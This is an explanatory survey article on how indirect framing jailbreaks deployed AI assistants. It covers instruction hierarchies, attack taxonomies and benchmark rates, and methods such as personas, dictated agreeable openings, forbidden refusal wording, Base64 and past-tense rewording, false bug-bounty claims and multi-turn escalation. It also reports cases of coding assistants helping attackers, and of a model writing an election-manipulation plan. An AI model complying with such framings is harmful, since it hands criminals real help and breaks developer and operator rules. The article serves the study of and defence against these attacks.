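# Jailbreaking Deployed AI Assistants by Indirect Framing, Including Renamed Reasoning Tags, and Why It Works

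## What a deployed assistant reads and where its rules are kept

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its developer or operator meant it to refuse. These models are large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time and that companies offer to the public as chatbots, coding tools and customer-service assistants. Developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon, and the businesses that deploy them add their own rules. People get past both kinds of rule without touching the model's internals, often just by rewording a request. Indirect framing means presenting a refused request in another role, purpose, form or format while keeping its substance. A user might recast the request as a scene in a story, or ask for the answer inside a rigid document structure. In one documented family of jailbreaks, the user asks the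 model to put its reasoning somewhere its instructions did not name, such as under a renamed tag.

Whether a reworded request gets past a rule depends on which part of the system holds the rule and how much of the conversation that part reads.

### One request from arrival to answer

A customer asks a retailer's assistant whether a kettle that arrived broken qualifies for a refund. The message may first pass through an input filter, a separate classifier that looks for signs of abuse and can stop the exchange before the model runs. Software then assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive for this reply. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, including the assistant's name, the refund policy and subjects to avoid. It then adds descriptions of any tools (such as an order lookup), the earlier turns of the conversation,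 and finally the customer's question.

Many current models write a reasoning trace before answering. Products often hide this working text from users. If the model requests the order record in its trace, the software runs the lookup and adds the result to the context. The model then continues from there and writes its answer, which an output filter may inspect before the customer sees it. Many products lack one or more of these parts, and a model that someone downloads and runs at home may have no filter or system prompt.

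*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single continuous stream of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. The retailer's instructions, the customer's question, the order record and the model's own notes all arrive in that stream, one after another. A language model therefore receives commands and data through the same channel, whereas ordinary software usually has some way to separate them. A database, for example, can accept a query through one channel and the values a customer typed through another, so that nothing the customer types can run as a command.

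A deployed assistant reads text marked with role tags, which show whether each part comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Reasoning tags mark the start and end of the model's reasoning trace. OpenAI's documentation of one such message format ranks five roles by which takes priority in a conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The format also separates the model's reasoning from the answer meant for the user. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of attacks on this arrangement, combines several vendors' documents into one unofficial ranking.

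| Text in the context | Who writes it | Authority it should carry |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's system prompt | The company that provides the model | Full |
| Operator's system prompt and most tool definitions | The business that deploys the assistant | High |
| User's message | The user | Medium |
| Earlier answers and reasoning | The model | Low or none, depending on the vendor |
| Tool output, web pages, uploaded files, text quoted inside a user's message | Anyone | None |

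They place the developer's hard rules and safety training above every row, and these are supposed to hold even if the context doesn't mention them.

The model's own reasoning has almost no authority in this ranking, yet it strongly influences what the model does because, as Ye and colleagues point out, a reasoning tag marks text for the model to trust and act on. Outside text that passes for reasoning may therefore gain an influence that no vendor's ranking grants it, which is one case of what they call role confusion. Role tags are also just text in the context, where any token can in principle affect what the model writes next. The model therefore has to be trained to give the same sentence more weight in a system prompt than in a web page.

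### Three places to keep a rule

Suppose the retailer wants to be sure its assistant never gives one customer's address to another. The rule can be in the model's weights, the system prompt, or code outside the model.

Refusal training puts a rule in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer trains the model on harmful requests until it reliably declines them. Nothing checks a new request against the rule. The model has only a learned tendency to refuse, which may not extend beyond the examples it was trained on. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed jailbreak research in September 2026, also built an agent, a system in which a model plans and calls tools, and tested it without any added defence. With the small open model Qwen3.5-4B writing the final response, the agent gave harmful help on 3.67% of the plainly worded harmful prompts in XSTest, a standard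 test set. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, the figure was 2.51%. They then applied nine published jailbreak methods to 50 harmful instructions from another set. The undefended agent gave harmful help in 34% of attempts on average, and in 76% under the most effective method.

That gap shows that a low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is poor evidence of how a model will handle the same requests in disguise. It is only a rough measure of the effect of rewording, because the two sets of prompts differ, the most effective method finds its wording by automated search, and these models are much smaller than the ones the leading companies deploy.

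In the system prompt, the rule about addresses is a sentence. The model again has to enforce it, this time through its trained habit of putting the operator's text above the user's, an order of priority that researchers call the instruction hierarchy. Operators keep many kinds of rules this way. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests restrictions on the language and layout of replies, permitted topics, what the assistant may disclose, and which tools it may call and with what arguments. An operator can change such a rule in a minute without access to the weights. But the model receives the rule as part of the same text that contains the messages of anyone trying to override it.

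Code outside the model can also enforce rules. The retailer can write the order lookup so that it returns only the logged-in customer's records. No phrasing will then get someone else's address out of the model through that tool, because the model never receives it. Mia and colleagues describe a more general version called Progent, which compares every tool call with a list of permitted tools and arguments and decides by fixed rules. Because Progent checks only tool calls, it can't catch harmful text in the answer itself.

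Filters also run outside the model, but they are less reliable. A filter is usually a trained classifier that estimates whether a text is harmful, so it misses some harmful texts and blocks some harmless ones. Of the 16 defences that Mia and colleagues tested, two blocked every prompt in XSTest, including all 250 harmless ones. Blocking a harmless request is called a false refusal, and a defence that blocks every request makes the assistant useless. An output filter also reads the answer only after the agent has used its tools, which is too late to stop it from sending an email or deleting a file.

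### What attackers want

Some attackers want harmful content, such as instructions for a crime or abusive material. The developer's refusal training is the main barrier to these attacks, often supplemented by filters.

Other attackers want hidden text, such as the system prompt or the reasoning trace. Both are part of the text the model is continuing, so it can draw on them whenever it writes. Only its training, or an output filter that detects the hidden text, keeps them out of the answer.

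The remaining target is a restriction set by the operator. The retailer, for example, may limit its assistant to orders and refunds, or forbid it to recommend a competitor. The developer could hardly have trained the assistant on that particular rule, since it did not know the rule would exist. Unless the operator also enforces the restriction in code, it exists only in the system prompt.

### Jailbreaks, injections and other attacks

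Prompt injection is an attack in which a model obeys text from a low-authority source, such as a web page, as if it came from a higher-authority one. Damianakis and Psounis formalise this by defining the context as C = (s, u, d), where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data, such as retrieved documents and tool output. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work with. An attacker inserts a text x into u (direct injection) or into some part of d (indirect injection), choosing x to maximise the probability that a fixed judge finds the response to have achieved a chosen objective in breach of the policy in force.

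"Jailbreak" refers to a result and "prompt injection" to a method, and authors disagree about how the two categories overlap. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) treats a jailbreak as a special case of prompt injection in which a user's prompt evades safety policy. Damianakis and Psounis think the categories overlap but neither contains the other. A role-play request sent to a model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak without being an injection, because it overrides nobody's instructions. If a user talks a shop's support assistant into recommending a competitor, that is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the shop's rules. They class the extraction of a confidential system prompt the same way. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past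 an explicit safety policy.

These narrower senses mostly leave out the operator's ordinary restrictions. The wider sense covers whatever the developer or the operator meant the model to refuse. Its advantage is that it applies wherever the same technique is used, since a person who invents a role for the model can use it against the developer's rules or the operator's. Damianakis and Psounis note that personas and devices for suppressing refusals began in jailbreak research and recur in injections against applications.

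The attacks described so far work through the prompt. An attacker who has a model's weights can also retrain it or disable the internal feature that refusal depends on, after which a plain request may be enough. Other attackers leave the weights unchanged and search for a string of tokens that makes compliance likely. The best-known method of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient, guides the search with the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output. Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible 50-token strings, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at about 10^250, which is far too many to search without some such guide.

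Indirect framing doesn't require access to the model's weights or gradients. The attacker starts with an idea about what might make the request look acceptable and types a prompt based on it into the chat window. Framing and automated search overlap, because some programs use one model to write readable prompts against another and keep refining them. The resulting prompts can look just like ones a person wrote, and they presumably work for the same reasons.

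### Attack success rate

Researchers mostly report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result, as judged by a stated test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, compute it as

ASR = (responses under attack that violate the standard) / (responses under attack that the judge evaluated).

A rate like this means little without a baseline, since models also give some unsafe answers to plain requests. The benchmark therefore tests eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts across eleven kinds of hazard, first unaltered and then transformed by a jailbreak method. The simulated attacker could send only one message and could not see the weights or the system prompt. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models, however, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have recognised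 the jailbreak and refused it, or failed to understand the transformed prompt, and the data do not separate these explanations.

Success rates from different studies are seldom comparable. Some researchers count any answer short of an outright refusal as a success, while others count only answers that would actually help someone do harm. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the published rates for the attacks they used, and they cite these differing definitions and the age of the models in the original papers as reasons.

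The benchmark's judge, an automated ensemble of language models, is another source of doubt. On a sample labelled by people, it marked 37.9% of the safe responses as unsafe. If it had erred that often on the full run, the measured rate would have been at least 37.9% even if every response had been safe. It must therefore have done better on the full run than on the sample, but the published figures don't show how much better. The rise between the two conditions is more trustworthy than the rate in either one, though the judge may also err more often on responses to jailbreaks than on responses to plain requests.

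### The size of the field and two ways to sort it

Totals for known attacks depend on whether one counts methods, categories or individual strings. Mia and colleagues searched the literature from 2022 to August 2026 and found 271 candidate studies or methods on attacks and 88 on defences. After removing duplicates and work outside their scope, they catalogued 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, extracted a taxonomy with 507 lowest-level categories from 932 security studies, although 106 of those categories come from reasoning about possible threats and have no recorded attacks. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack texts. Most of these texts probably fail, since only about 2% of the distinct entries to two public competitions in the collection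 achieved their objective.

The September systematisation sorts attacks by whether they need access to the model's internals. It groups attacks that need this access by optimisation method, and the rest by the surface they go through: the user's messages, the agent's planning and reasoning, its tools, its memory, or its exchanges with other agents. It sorts defences by system layer: safety training, input filters, controls on the model's internal state, output checks, and code that guards memory, plans, tools and messages between agents.

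MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, took another approach in February 2026. Its taxonomy, the work of Maple and colleagues, covers only single prompts from a user and sorts them by mechanism, whatever the harm requested. Sorting by harm, they argue, would lump different tricks together and hide which defence had failed. Each prompt goes under exactly one of seventeen end categories, according to its dominant mechanism, and these belong to four families:

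- Perturbation keeps the request and alters its spelling or phrasing.
- Encoding abuse changes how the text represents the request, through character codes or a structured wrapper.
- Overt carriers work in plain language, either by telling the model to disregard its rules or by giving it a part to play.
- Composition and ordering depends on arrangement, such as harmless context around a harmful core, or a request in fragments.

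The MLCommons (2026) taxonomy does not cover conversations over several turns, injections through outside documents or attacks on training. MLCommons presented it as groundwork and published no scores with it.

Grouping attacks by mechanism is more useful for understanding indirect framing than grouping them by where they enter the system. The systematisation puts most framings into one large group, attacks through the user's messages, which includes both requests recast as programming exercises and prompts produced by an automated fuzzer. The MLCommons scheme separates them, and results from the October benchmark, which adopted that scheme, show that the difference matters. Maple and colleagues measured unsafe responses in 35.7% of cases for role-play and templates and 32.8% for structured wrappers, compared with between 12.0% and 14.9% for direct orders to ignore the rules, character-level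 encoding and both kinds of perturbation. Requests given a reason or a structured wrapper succeeded more often than those in disguised spelling, though some of the encoded prompts may have failed only because the models could not decode them. The benchmark has no figure for content framing and deception, perhaps the category closest to indirect framing in the everyday sense, because Maple and colleagues dropped the one attack that represented it after finding a limitation in their automated judge.

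## Framings that set helpfulness against refusal

A role-play prompt usually states the forbidden request in plain language, so a model that refuses the same request when it appears alone should be able to recognise it. Yet role-play and templates drew more unsafe responses than altered spelling did in the October MLCommons benchmark. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that such cases result from "competing objectives", in which the framing brings the model's training to refuse into conflict with something else it learned to do, and the model does that instead of refusing.

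### Three kinds of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and so learns how texts of every sort usually continue. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. For most requests, these kinds of training favour the same answer. If a user asks outright for help with a burglary, refusal training favours declining, and a refusal is also an ordinary way for such an exchange to continue. The jailbreaker rewords the request so that refusing would mean ignoring a series of harmless instructions, or writing something that almost never follows the text so far.

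Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to what the training optimises. GPT-4 built on the method of an earlier OpenAI model, InstructGPT. In simplified form, that method adjusts the model to maximise

(reward for the answer) − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (success at predicting ordinary text)

where β and γ set the weight of the last two terms. Refusing a harmful request earns its reward through the first term. The other two hold the model near its earlier state, so even safety training has to trade some refusal against fluent continuation. On this account a bigger model trained in the same way would have the same weakness, and Wei and colleagues suggest that a full cure may require teaching human values from pretraining onwards. They treat mismatched generalisation, where a model's ability extends to inputs that refusal training never covered, as a separate cause.

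### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since superseded. Their main set was 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's adversarial testing, so the companies could already have trained against them. They tried 30 methods, including a control that sent each prompt unchanged, and labelled every answer by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. On-topic answers counted as successes even if they were inaccurate, which favours the attacker.

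Two of the methods had controls. One method told the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, and its control specified a neutral greeting instead. The other forbade the usual wording of a refusal, and its control reversed those rules to encourage an apology. If extra instructions alone had confused the models, the controls should have worked about as well as the original methods.

| How the request arrived | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
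|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| With an agreeable opening dictated | 22% | 0% |
| With a neutral greeting dictated | 6% | 0% |
| With refusal wording forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| With those rules turned round | 0% | 0% |
| In a popular role-play prompt from a public website | 75% | 0% |
| In the combination of methods that worked best on that model | 94% | 84% |
| By any of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

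The evidence about openings is thin because, with 32 prompts, 22% is seven successes and 6% is two. On Claude v1.3, the dictated opening never worked. The evidence about refusal wording is firmer, with eight successes against none on GPT-4 and five against none on Claude. Combining methods mattered far more than which single method was used. Neither model would answer a further 317 prompts when asked plainly, but at least one of the three strongest methods succeeded on 96% of them with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

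Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' internals or training data, so their evidence for competing objectives comes from testing prompts. Prompts designed to make the objectives conflict worked, but they worked less well when the researchers removed the part meant to cause the conflict.

### Why the opening of an answer mattered so much

A prompt that tells the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase exploits both instruction-following training and pretraining. Developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, and an instruction to begin cheerfully looks harmless. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, because in ordinary text people rarely agree with enthusiasm and then decline.

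Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why refusal training did so little at that point. They compared safety-trained models from two families of small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with their base versions, which lacked that training. Both versions processed the same harmful answers, and the researchers measured how far their predictions diverged at every token. The gap was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Training had taught the models how to start a refusal but had changed little about how they would continue a harmful answer already under way.

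The arithmetic shows how a model can pass safety tests in that condition. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h)

Training can stop a model from ever opening its reply to a harmful request with agreement, even if it would still always give the harmful answer after such an opening. The model then looks safe whenever it chooses its own first word.

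Qi and colleagues also gave the first words of an apology to base models that had not been trained to refuse anything. Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. When they gave the safety-trained Llama model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with forty tokens in 57.0%. That attack needs software that lets the caller write the beginning of the model's answer. A user in a chat window can only ask for a particular beginning, and the model may decline to write it. This probably explains part of the gap between these rates and the 22% that Wei and colleagues measured on GPT-4.

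Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to stop once it has begun to help with a harmful request. People who write example answers don't begin by helping with a crime and then stop halfway. When a developer trains a model by grading its answers, the model soon begins nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so hardly any of the graded answers begin by helping.

Qi and colleagues proposed writing the missing examples, each of which pairs a harmful request with the first tokens of a harmful answer, followed abruptly by a refusal. They trained the Llama model on 256 of these, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. Harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after a five-token opening, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after forty tokens. The model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The gain was smaller against suffixes found by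 automated search, where harmful answers fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same group's harmful prompts, so shallow training can't have been the only reason those attacks worked.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, its measure of how strongly training suppressed the text rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. The models also resisted supplied openings better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses what a model already represents. Partway through an answer, the method inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the model's internal state at that point. This state separates harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. Readings at the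 answer's ordinary words separate them much less clearly. Evidently, a model can keep writing a harmful answer even when its internal state contains a usable signal that the answer is harmful.

These methods help a model stop after it has begun to write something recognisably harmful. They should be less effective against a framing that disguises harmful text as, for example, a scene in a novel or a contractor's test report.

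### Personas and fiction

In a persona jailbreak, the user gives the model a character to play, often one with no rules, and detailed directions for playing it. The directions strengthen the model's tendency to follow instructions, since each is harmless by itself and refusing would break all of them at once. Because a character's next line normally stays in character, the persona also strengthens the model's tendency to continue the text in the same way. DAN, a persona that users of early ChatGPT shared widely, also required every answer to begin with the character's name.

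Fiction and hypotheticals work in much the same way, but they don't ask the model to play a character. The user asks for a story in which someone does the forbidden thing, or asks what would happen if someone did. Writing crime novels is a legitimate use of an assistant, so training to be helpful favours it, and a story that builds towards a plan reads oddly if the plan is left out. The level of detail usually decides whether the result is dangerous, and a thriller rarely needs instructions that would work in real life to make its conspirator convincing.

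Developers first responded to persona jailbreaks with training that targeted them. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play prompt they tried on it failed. But Claude also refused a harmless control request made under the same personas. It seems to have learned to reject role-play prompts regardless of what they requested. Attacks that combined other techniques, without a persona, still succeeded on most of the harmful prompts tested.

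Where a persona prompt is placed can matter more than its wording. When Wei and colleagues sent GPT-4 one role-play prompt as a user message, it failed on all 32 requests. The same text succeeded on 53% of them when placed in the system prompt, which ordinary users of a deployed assistant can't edit.

### Claims of permission

Unlike a persona, a claim of permission would often make the request acceptable if it were true, since companies do pay people to attack their systems. The claim gives the model grounds to treat the request as ordinary work, which favours following the instruction and weakens the case for refusing. The model usually cannot check whether the claim is true.

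Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, reported in August 2026 on how attackers use such claims. AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave logs of users' prompts on their machines, and Talos had collected many of these logs from attackers. One of the most common approaches was simply to state that the user owned the equipment. Other prompts called the work a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, or a capture-the-flag contest, in which players attack targets set up for the game. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate trickery, and in many cases the model went ahead without asking for more.

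Talos describes about ten operations in detail but gives neither the number of logs nor the share of requests that models refused. The sample overrepresents people who were careless enough to expose their logs, and probably those who got enough help to keep going. The logs are therefore good evidence that a plain claim can be enough, but a poor basis for estimating how often it works.

The individual cases are more mixed than Talos's conclusion that guardrails gave little protection. One Portuguese-speaking operator left records of 64 sessions. In some, the model declined to run an exploit against a live website and asked for written authorisation, and it recognised and refused a form designed to steal passwords. In others, a brief claim to own the server was enough for it to begin attacking passwords. A Chinese-speaking operator called the work a capture-the-flag contest, although the targets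 appeared to be live services, including surveillance cameras. The assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions for that operator over two sessions.

Some attackers stored their framing so that they would not have to repeat it. A fraudster, probably Russian-speaking, wrote into the assistant's persistent memory that every target had prior approval and that it should not question the user's intentions, so this text was in the context from the start of each new session. A Spanish-speaking operator combined a criminal persona with standing instructions in configuration files. The model refused anyway. The operator then got the work done with an uncensored model, a workaround that better refusal training at one company cannot prevent.

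Better-organised attackers have used the same approach. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that attackers in a 2025 hacking campaign told Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks so that Claude never had the full context. Talos found a more developed version of this in the Hephaestus toolkit, which divided each operation among more than a dozen narrowly defined agents and described their tasks in neutral words. Talos found little or no sign that any model had objected.

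Developers respond both within the conversation, where models now sometimes ask for a contract or the address of a bug-bounty programme, and by investigating accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case, the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Investigators can compare weeks of activity, which makes a false claim easier to spot than in a single conversation, but some of the harm may already have happened by then.

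### Persuasion

Some users argue with a refusal instead of rewording the request. This relies on the assistant's training to be helpful, which presumably teaches it to reconsider when a user offers a correction or new facts.

This happened over five sessions in one of the Talos cases. The user wanted to email tens of millions of addresses under the pretence of an account update. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the user argued about the law, the model conceded the general point but still objected to the deceptive subject line. Finally, the user said the addresses belonged to former members of his own site, and the model reversed its assessment completely. It even supplied an innocent explanation of its own for file names that pointed to other companies. Talos found that the datasets contradicted the user's claim.

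In that exchange the legal argument failed, but a false fact worked. Similarly, the model kept objecting when a user building a tool to flood websites with traffic insisted that the devices involved were his own virtual machines, but it had already built the basic tool on the strength of his earlier story about testing a home network. Talos also saw users get past an objection just by repeating "bug bounty", so insistence sometimes works. A handful of conversations, chosen because they were interesting, can't show which kind of argument is more effective in general.

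### Escalation over many turns

An attacker who spreads a request over a conversation can avoid making it in full. Russinovich and Salem (2025) describe Crescendo, a method that begins with harmless messages and builds on the model's replies. Each request goes only a little further than one the model has already complied with, so instruction following favours complying again. The earlier replies also stay in the context and may work much like the supplied openings that Qi and colleagues tested, except that the model wrote them itself.

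Tests that stop after one message miss attacks that develop over several turns. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet*, people working over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported failure rates below 10% under automated, single-message attacks. This comparison can't separate the effect of having more turns from the effect of using human attackers. Those defences are now old, but the problem persists. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%.

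*Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes the best-documented long conversation. The exchange with Claude Opus 4.6 ran to nearly 50,000 words over several days in the weeks before the US midterm elections. It began with an alternative-history story unrelated to elections, then moved gradually to the present day as Claude wrote increasingly detailed fiction about foreign interference. When asked how well its ideas would work, Claude revised them in response to criticisms, and it eventually wrote an 11-page plan for manipulating the midterms.

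An anonymous source showed the approach to the publication Transformer, which then got a similar result on a separate account. Transformer withheld the prompts. The two successes show that the approach can work more than once, but without a count of failed attempts, its success rate is unknown. Nobody tested whether the plan Claude produced would have worked. Because the conversation combined fiction, escalation and persuasion, it is impossible to tell which of them got past Claude's refusal training.

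In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson pointed to the company's usage policy, which forbids election-related abuse, including using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, reports tests for this kind of pressure. In simulated influence operations over several turns, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. On single prompts, the figures were 99.8% and 100%. The investigation's findings on Opus 4.6 don't contradict these scores, which are for other models. Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 4.7, but paying users could still select it in October.

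The drop from single prompts to conversations is still informative. If the model withstood 94% of whole conversations, and if repeated attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 46% chance of making it fail at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each one may do better.

Anthropic has also published evidence on how often people try. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from a single week, or around five, included requests that broke Anthropic's election policies. After the vote, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that misuse had remained rare. Both findings are compatible with Transformer's, because a safeguard can be easy to defeat even if few people try. Such counts may also miss violations, since a plan that emerges from several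 days of fiction is harder to recognise than a direct request.

### The cost of refusing honest professionals

A developer could defeat false claims of permission by training models to ignore all such claims, but the models might then refuse to help legitimate researchers. One user in the Talos logs, whom Talos judged to be a legitimate researcher, opened with the same claim that other users made falsely. The user had set up a workspace for a private bug-bounty programme, with a list of the systems covered, the systems excluded and the payments on offer. The model cooperated throughout and helped produce more than 40 documented findings.

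Refusals put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can switch to an uncensored model and a company's security staff may not be free to. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, argues on these grounds that defenders need to be able to adjust the guardrails on the AI they use. People also disagree about which requests are attacks. During the dispute over Claude Fable in June 2026, the security expert Katie Moussouris judged in an Atlantic article, quoted by Willison (2026), that the jailbreak in a White House report was only "the model working as intended" for defence.

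Asking for proof is an obvious compromise and should stop the laziest claims, but it has limits even when the proof is real. One extortionist whom Anthropic investigated claimed to have collected legitimate bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they were extorting. If so, they could have shown a model real evidence of a legitimate relationship with the victims.

Measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones shows the trade-off between the two errors. Anthropic's single-prompt election test pairs 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material, so a model that refused everything would score only 50%. Claude v1.3 rejected all role play, so it would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of harmful role-play prompts.

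A more promising approach is to give the claim less weight as the possible damage grows. In one of the Talos conversations, the model agreed to confirm flaws it could check by reading data, but declined to change or delete anything on a live system, "regardless of bug bounty context". Under such a rule, an honest tester can still carry out the remaining steps by hand, with some loss of convenience. A liar gains less from the lie, although confirming a flaw still helps someone who means to exploit it. Nick Biasini of Talos advises companies not to rely on the model for this protection at all. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that he recommends they log what AI agents do on their networks and set decoys to trap hostile ones.

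## Framings that safety training did not cover

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) got harmful answers from all eight models in their main test by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Most of the models refused nearly all the same requests when asked directly. Competing objectives explain this poorly, because a past-tense question contains no character to play, no claim of permission, and no instruction that a refusal would break. Mismatched generalisation, the other cause that Wei and colleagues proposed, fits better. The model understands the question, but its refusal training may never have covered the past tense.

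Pretraining covers a large share of what people have written, including verse, program code and text in many languages. Refusal training adds a far smaller and less varied set of examples, and many different rules would fit those examples equally well. A model could learn to decline requests that would help someone do harm, or only requests that contain certain words. If the examples are all blunt requests in modern prose, both rules produce the same refusals during training, and a model that has learned the wrong one will still pass any test made of similar requests. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, published in 2025, found that direct refusal training makes models rely on superficial shortcuts.

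### Encodings and less common languages

A disguised request works only if the model can read it. Wei and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Base64, a public standard for writing data as a string of letters and digits. In their main version, both the request and the answer were in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read it, so 91% of its replies were unclear and only 3% gave the harmful answer. The more capable GPT-4 answered 34% of the 32 harmful requests, compared with 3% in plain English. Claude v1.3 answered 38%, compared with none in plain English. With ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, 62% of GPT-4's replies were unclear. Wei and colleagues warned that a successor might learn to read ROT13, which would give attackers another way to disguise requests.

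When the request was in Base64 but the answer was in ordinary text, GPT-4 complied 9% of the time and Claude never did. Encoding both worked much better. Qi and colleagues later found that refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. In Base64, those tokens look nothing like the usual start of a refusal, which may explain the difference.

Translation exploited the same gap. Also in 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that the model gave harmful help with 79% of a standard set of requests when the requests were translated into languages with little text online. But by 2024, according to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the common methods of refusal training tended to carry over from one language to another.

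Simple encodings have largely stopped working on the leading models. *aiXamine* (2026), a benchmark that scores resistance to enciphered requests out of 100, gives GPT-4o 65 and Claude 3.5 72, but GPT-5 97 and Claude 4.5 almost 100. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, rewrote 7,826 harmful requests with six fixed transformations, including Base64, character ciphers, splitting the request into pieces and a stock role-play prompt. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if four of five judge models agreed that it was harmful. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco did not run these attacks on the newer Fable 5.1, and the six transformations did not include translation, tense or verse.

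### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 20 past-tense versions of each. They counted a request as answered if any of its 20 versions got an unsafe reply. They scored the replies with two judge models and a rule-based check, and repeated the experiment in the future tense. They later tested OpenAI's first reasoning models as well, including o1-preview.

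| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 as judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 as judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 70B as judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

Allowing 20 attempts inflates the success rates, but a single past-tense attempt on GPT-4o succeeded 57% of the time. The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Claude's was half as high under the second judge, though the rise was large under every judge.

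The future tense was less effective than the past tense on every model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training may include more requests about future or hypothetical acts, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The past tense worked nearly every time on most models for requests about hacking and fraud, and less often for harassment and disinformation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests about harassment and disinformation contain more telltale words, which would fit a model that had learned to refuse requests because of particular words.

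OpenAI had apparently fixed a weakness it knew about, to an older attack that uses adversarial suffixes, but the weakness to past-tense requests remained. Suffixes that an automated search had found on another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on only 1% to GPT-4o. Putting requests in the past tense worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Further training easily closed the new gap, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, then tested it on the other 50. When the refusals made up 2% of the mixture, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and false refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack stopped working, but the model refused 22% of the borderline harmless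 requests. A developer can therefore train a model to resist a known form with a few hundred examples, but must first learn that the form is a problem. Newer models have replaced all those in the table, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models handle the past tense.

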